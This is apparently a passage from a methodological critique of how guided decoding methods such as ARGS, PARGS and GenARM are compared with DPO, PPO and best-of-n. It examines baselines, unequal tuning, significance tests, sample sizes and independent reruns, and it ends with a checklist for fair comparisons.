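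Offline DPO is a reasonable baseline for ARGS, PARGS and GenARM, because their reward models also learn from fixed preference pairs. Beating it shows that guidance makes better use of those pairs, but not that guidance would beat the best fine-tuned model a developer could train, since the developer could also use the reward model to score new responses during training.

Lanchantin and colleagues' win rates, with GPT-4o as judge, imply under the Bradley-Terry formula that online DPO would beat offline DPO about 72% of the time. If the same gap existed in Han and colleagues' dialogue test, a guided model that beat offline DPO 65% of the time would beat online DPO only 42% of the time. The two studies used different base models, data and training methods, so the 42% is an illustration rather than an estimate, but a change of baseline could plausibly reverse the result.

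The published dialogue results follow this pattern. Guidance clearly outperformed offline DPO in Han and colleagues' study but did not clearly outperform online DPO in Mudgal and colleagues' study, though weak prefix scorers may explain part of the difference. On response length, where the scorer was accurate, token-level guidance beat online DPO.

The dataset also limits how much fine-tuning helps. In Ivison and colleagues' tests on equal amounts of data, DPO gained 1.0 point from HH and 4.2 points from UltraFeedback. Most comparisons of guidance with fine-tuning use HH. A guided model trained on HH is limited by the same data, so the comparison can still be fair, but a tie on HH doesn't show that guidance would match fine-tuning on better data.

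### Unequal tuning

Guided decoding is much easier to tune than RLHF, because trying another guidance strength takes a few hundred new responses, while trying another KL penalty takes a new training run. Even researchers who mean to be fair will therefore tend to test more settings of their own method than of the RLHF baseline.

For summaries, Rashid and colleagues tested 15 combinations of guidance strength and number of candidate tokens. For DPO, they list one configuration for each of two base models. Both configurations use one pass through the data, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the rest. They list no DPO settings for UltraFeedback, the task on which DPO failed the check.

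The sweep shows how much a poor setting can lower the reward. At a guidance strength of 1.5, PARGS had a reward of 3.88 with 10 candidates per step but 2.07 with 15. DPO run at a single setting, without a similar sweep, could fall just as far short of its best reward.

Han and colleagues tried three learning rates for DPO but kept β, the weight of its KL penalty, at 0.1. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025), which uses a DPO model as a token-level reward, suggests that β should be tuned too. In its experiments, raising β above the starting point of 0.05 lowered the responses' scores under every decoding strategy. The best β depends on the data, so a smaller value might have improved Han and colleagues' DPO model a lot or not at all.

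Guided methods can also be poorly tuned when they serve as baselines. *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested ARGS against a rival decoding method on translation. The researchers gave ARGS a new base model and a new reward model but kept the published guidance strength of 1.5. Reward scales are arbitrary, so the same strength can have a different effect with a different reward model. If the new model's scores were spread twice as widely, a strength of 1.5 would have the effect of 3.0 with the old one. The researchers took more care with sample counts, and also ran best-of-n on a randomized version of ARGS, with n set so that it generated about as many tokens as its competitors. They kept the ordinary version because it did better.

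Searching over settings also biases the results if researchers use the test prompts to choose the best one. Suppose 15 settings are equally good and each score has a standard error of 0.2. The highest of the 15 scores will on average be about 0.35 points too high, which is more than twice PARGS's lead over best-of-10 on summaries. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing settings on separate validation prompts.

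### A single n and a cap on length

The n in best-of-n is also a setting, and Rashid and colleagues fixed it at 10 in all their experiments. On summaries, PARGS beat best-of-10 by only 0.16 points. If the rewards for each post follow a bell curve, and best-of-n chooses by the score reported in the table, best-of-13 would have closed the gap and best-of-4 would have trailed by about 0.9 points. The choice of n could therefore have decided whether PARGS won by a large margin, won by a small one or lost. Testing several values of n would show at what n best-of-n catches up with PARGS and whether it was still improving.

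Length limits are easier to overlook. Generation usually stops after a fixed number of tokens, and methods that write longer responses reach the limit more often. Rashid and colleagues told GPT-4 not to penalize dialogue responses that the limit had cut off, and one of the sample responses in their instructions ends mid-sentence. A reward model can't follow such an instruction and may score an unfinished answer lower. A tight limit can also help a method by cutting off rambling that would have made it lose the comparison. Without knowing what share of each method's responses were truncated, readers can't tell which method the limit favored.

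### What 100 samples can show

PARGS had an average reward of 2.36 ± 0.20 on summaries, and best-of-10 had 2.20 ± 0.19. If the two sets of responses were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.20² + 0.19²) ≈ 0.28

The lead of 0.16 is a little over half of this, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. Yet Rashid and colleagues report that PARGS was significantly better, with a p-value of 0.008.

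Both can be true, because the two methods summarized the same posts. Some posts get low rewards whoever summarizes them, and comparing the methods post by post removes this shared variation. If the two methods' rewards have a correlation of ρ across posts, the standard error becomes

√(0.20² + 0.19² − 2ρ · 0.20 · 0.19)

At ρ = 0.5 it is 0.20, and the lead still isn't significant. An average lead of 0.16 would reach the reported p-value only if ρ were about 0.94, which is very high for two separately written summaries.

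A more likely explanation is the choice of test. Rashid and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences on individual posts by size and compares the ranks of the wins with those of the losses, so an enormous loss counts little more than a large one. If PARGS scored 0.8 points higher on 85 posts and 3.5 points lower on the other 15, its average lead would again be about 0.16, only one standard error from zero, but the signed-rank test would give overwhelming evidence in its favor. A significant result can therefore mean that PARGS is usually a little better, even if its average reward is no higher.

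The p-value also needs adjustment because it comes from a one-sided test, which can only detect that PARGS is better, and is one of five comparisons on the same task. A two-sided test would double it to 0.016, and the standard correction for five comparisons would then raise it to 0.08. The researchers list no p-value for PPO, whose average was slightly above PARGS's.

On dialogue, the same test favors fine-tuning. The p-value against DPO is 0.99, which in a one-sided test means about 0.01 in the other direction, although the averages differ by only 0.09. DPO's rewards were more spread out, so a few very poor responses may have hidden a consistent lead. GPT-4 preferred DPO on this task, 59% to 27%, which fits that explanation. However, the p-value against best-of-10 is only 0.89 even though best-of-10 leads by more than a point, so the dialogue figures may contain an error.

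Measuring win rates takes larger samples than most of these studies used. The table shows how many judged pairs a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting that the true win rate differs from 50%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level and assuming no ties.

| True win rate | Judged pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

PARGS's GPT-4 win rates on summaries were 55% to 59% against best-of-10, PPO and DPO. If each comes from 100 pairs, none is clearly different from 50%. It would take thousands of comparisons to distinguish MAVIS's 52% win rate over PARM from 50%. Large effects need far fewer comparisons. In the human evaluation against DPO, PARGS won 12 of 15 decided comparisons, which is just enough to rule out a tie, although the confidence interval runs from 52% to 96%.

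Extra responses to the same prompts improve precision less than extra prompts do. Each of Carleton and colleagues' averages covers 300 responses to only 100 prompts. If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, those 300 give only as much precision as 150 independent responses. Adding prompts also doesn't show how much the result depends on the training run. That variation can be large, as Han and colleagues found with three seeds. A study that trains each model once can establish that one trained model beat another, which is a weaker finding than that one method beats another.

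### Reruns by other researchers

Researchers who test someone else's guided decoder have no stake in making it look good. *LLMdoctor* (2026) introduces a new guided method and tests both it and four earlier decoding methods against DPO on HH. GPT-4o judged the outputs, and ties counted as half a win.

| Method | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| ARGS | 26.2% |
| Transfer-Q | 33.4% |
| CARDS | 41.6% |
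| GenARM | 52.3% |
| LLMdoctor | 61.0% |

Three of the four earlier methods lost to DPO, and GenARM was about level with it, as Xu and colleagues had found. The DPO baseline was far from fully tuned, since it used only one setting (one pass through the data, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and β at 0.1). It still passes the minimum check comfortably. LLMdoctor beat ordinary sampling 91% of the time and DPO 61% of the time, so by the Bradley-Terry formula DPO would beat ordinary sampling about 87% of the time. Better tuning would probably widen DPO's lead over ARGS, Transfer-Q and CARDS and might put it ahead of GenARM. LLMdoctor's win over DPO has the same weakness as the earlier claims, because the method's inventors ran the comparison and used only one DPO setting.

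The paper's margins of error don't help much in judging whether the test was large enough. It gives the ARGS result as 26.24 ± 0.17%. A standard error that small from sampling prompts would require about 64,000 independent comparisons. The margin more likely measures how much the result varied when the researchers repeated the evaluation on the same prompts, in which case the true uncertainty is larger.

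*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reran Controlled Decoding and ARGS with better safeguards. The researchers trained the Controlled Decoding scorer on 10 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, tuned it on 1,000 separate prompts, and tested both methods on another 1,000. They tuned ARGS on only 300 prompts because it was so slow. ARGS also required a reward model with the same tokenizer as the base model, which limited the choice of reward models.

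Standard Controlled Decoding didn't improve Llama 3 8B Instruct with any learning rate, network architecture or reward model the researchers tried. This is the most discouraging of the reruns, because the researchers tuned the method and used a test ten times the size of Rashid and colleagues'. But Meta had already trained this base model on human preferences, which left less room for improvement. The paper also proposes reshaping rewards before training the scorer, so a poor result for the standard version strengthens its case.

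*Alignment-Aware Decoding* uses guidance to improve a model that has already been fine-tuned. The method runs a DPO model alongside the model it was trained from and favors tokens that DPO made more likely. This takes two passes per token, so best-of-2 is a natural baseline. Guidance did better, but its lead narrowed as the researchers retrained the DPO model over several rounds. On PPO-trained models, the results were mixed. Guidance therefore seems to help most when fine-tuning has left room for improvement.

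All of these reruns come from groups with a competing method. There doesn't yet seem to be a study that tunes guidance, online DPO and PPO equally carefully and is run by researchers who invented none of them.

### What a fair comparison should report

- the untuned model's score beside every other method's, from the same evaluator
- the data and reward signal behind each method, including whether DPO was offline or online
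- the number of settings the researchers tried for each method, and the separate prompts they used to choose among them
- results for several values of n and several guidance strengths, with the compute per response
- average response lengths, the length limit and the share of responses that reached it
- the number of prompts and training runs, with confidence intervals for the differences on matched prompts
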